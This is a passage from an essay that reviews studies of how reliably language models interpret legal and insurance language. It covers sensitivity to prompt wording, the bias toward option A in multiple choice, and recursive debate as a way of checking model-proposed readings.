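The result also depended on the sentence the model was completing. In the later version, "first" was twice as likely as "second" in the phrase "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When Grimmelmann and colleagues turned the question into multiple choice, the model almost always picked option A, regardless of which filing it referred to.

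Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and phrased each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the customer was *not* covered. The model gave the same answer all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody isn't covered. Even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

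The researchers also compared GPT-4's answers with those of over 1,300 people. In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17% of the people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her. With the best phrasing and a cut-off they chose using the human answers, GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%.

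Arbel and Hoffman had partly answered these criticisms in their earlier proposal. They argued that the method needs only to be good enough for the many cases in which courts now use more expensive methods. They advised judges to check one model's answer against another's, and suggested that more advanced models tend to agree. Newsom became more cautious in a later case, where he compared several chatbots and described them as an aid to use alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

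Language models can fairly be compared with judges. A judge can also pick the dictionary that suits her, and three lower courts read the phrase in *King v. Burwell* in three ways. The models tested are also old. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond predicting text because they wanted to test the claim that reading huge amounts of ordinary English is enough. Current models may well be more stable.

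Stability wouldn't close the second gap, however. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that models from two companies both favoured option A, so models can agree for reasons unrelated to the contract. Three of the models in the insurance study gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked a yes-or-no question, so their consistency wouldn't help a judge decide any of them. Janeček and Sartor point out that there is no agreed correct answer about "No vehicles in the park" to test a model against. They would let lawyers use language models to suggest readings and reasons, but not treat a reading as correct because a model proposed it.

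Recursive debate is closer to that use, because the judge relies on the reasons and quotations that Alice and Bob produce, not on the probability a model assigns to the word "second". Grimmelmann and colleagues include adversarial testing among the ways a model's output might come to deserve some weight. In a debate about the marriage contract, Bob could quote every clause that mentions filing. Alice and Bob would probably still reach the question of whether a petition counts if the wife later withdrew it, and the judge would have to answer that herself if the contract didn't.

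The reliability problem returns if a language model replaces the judge, as in several of the debate experiments. Researchers could at least ask the model each leaf question in several wordings and refer the question to a person if the answers differ. With the older models in the insurance study, they would have had to refer almost every question.
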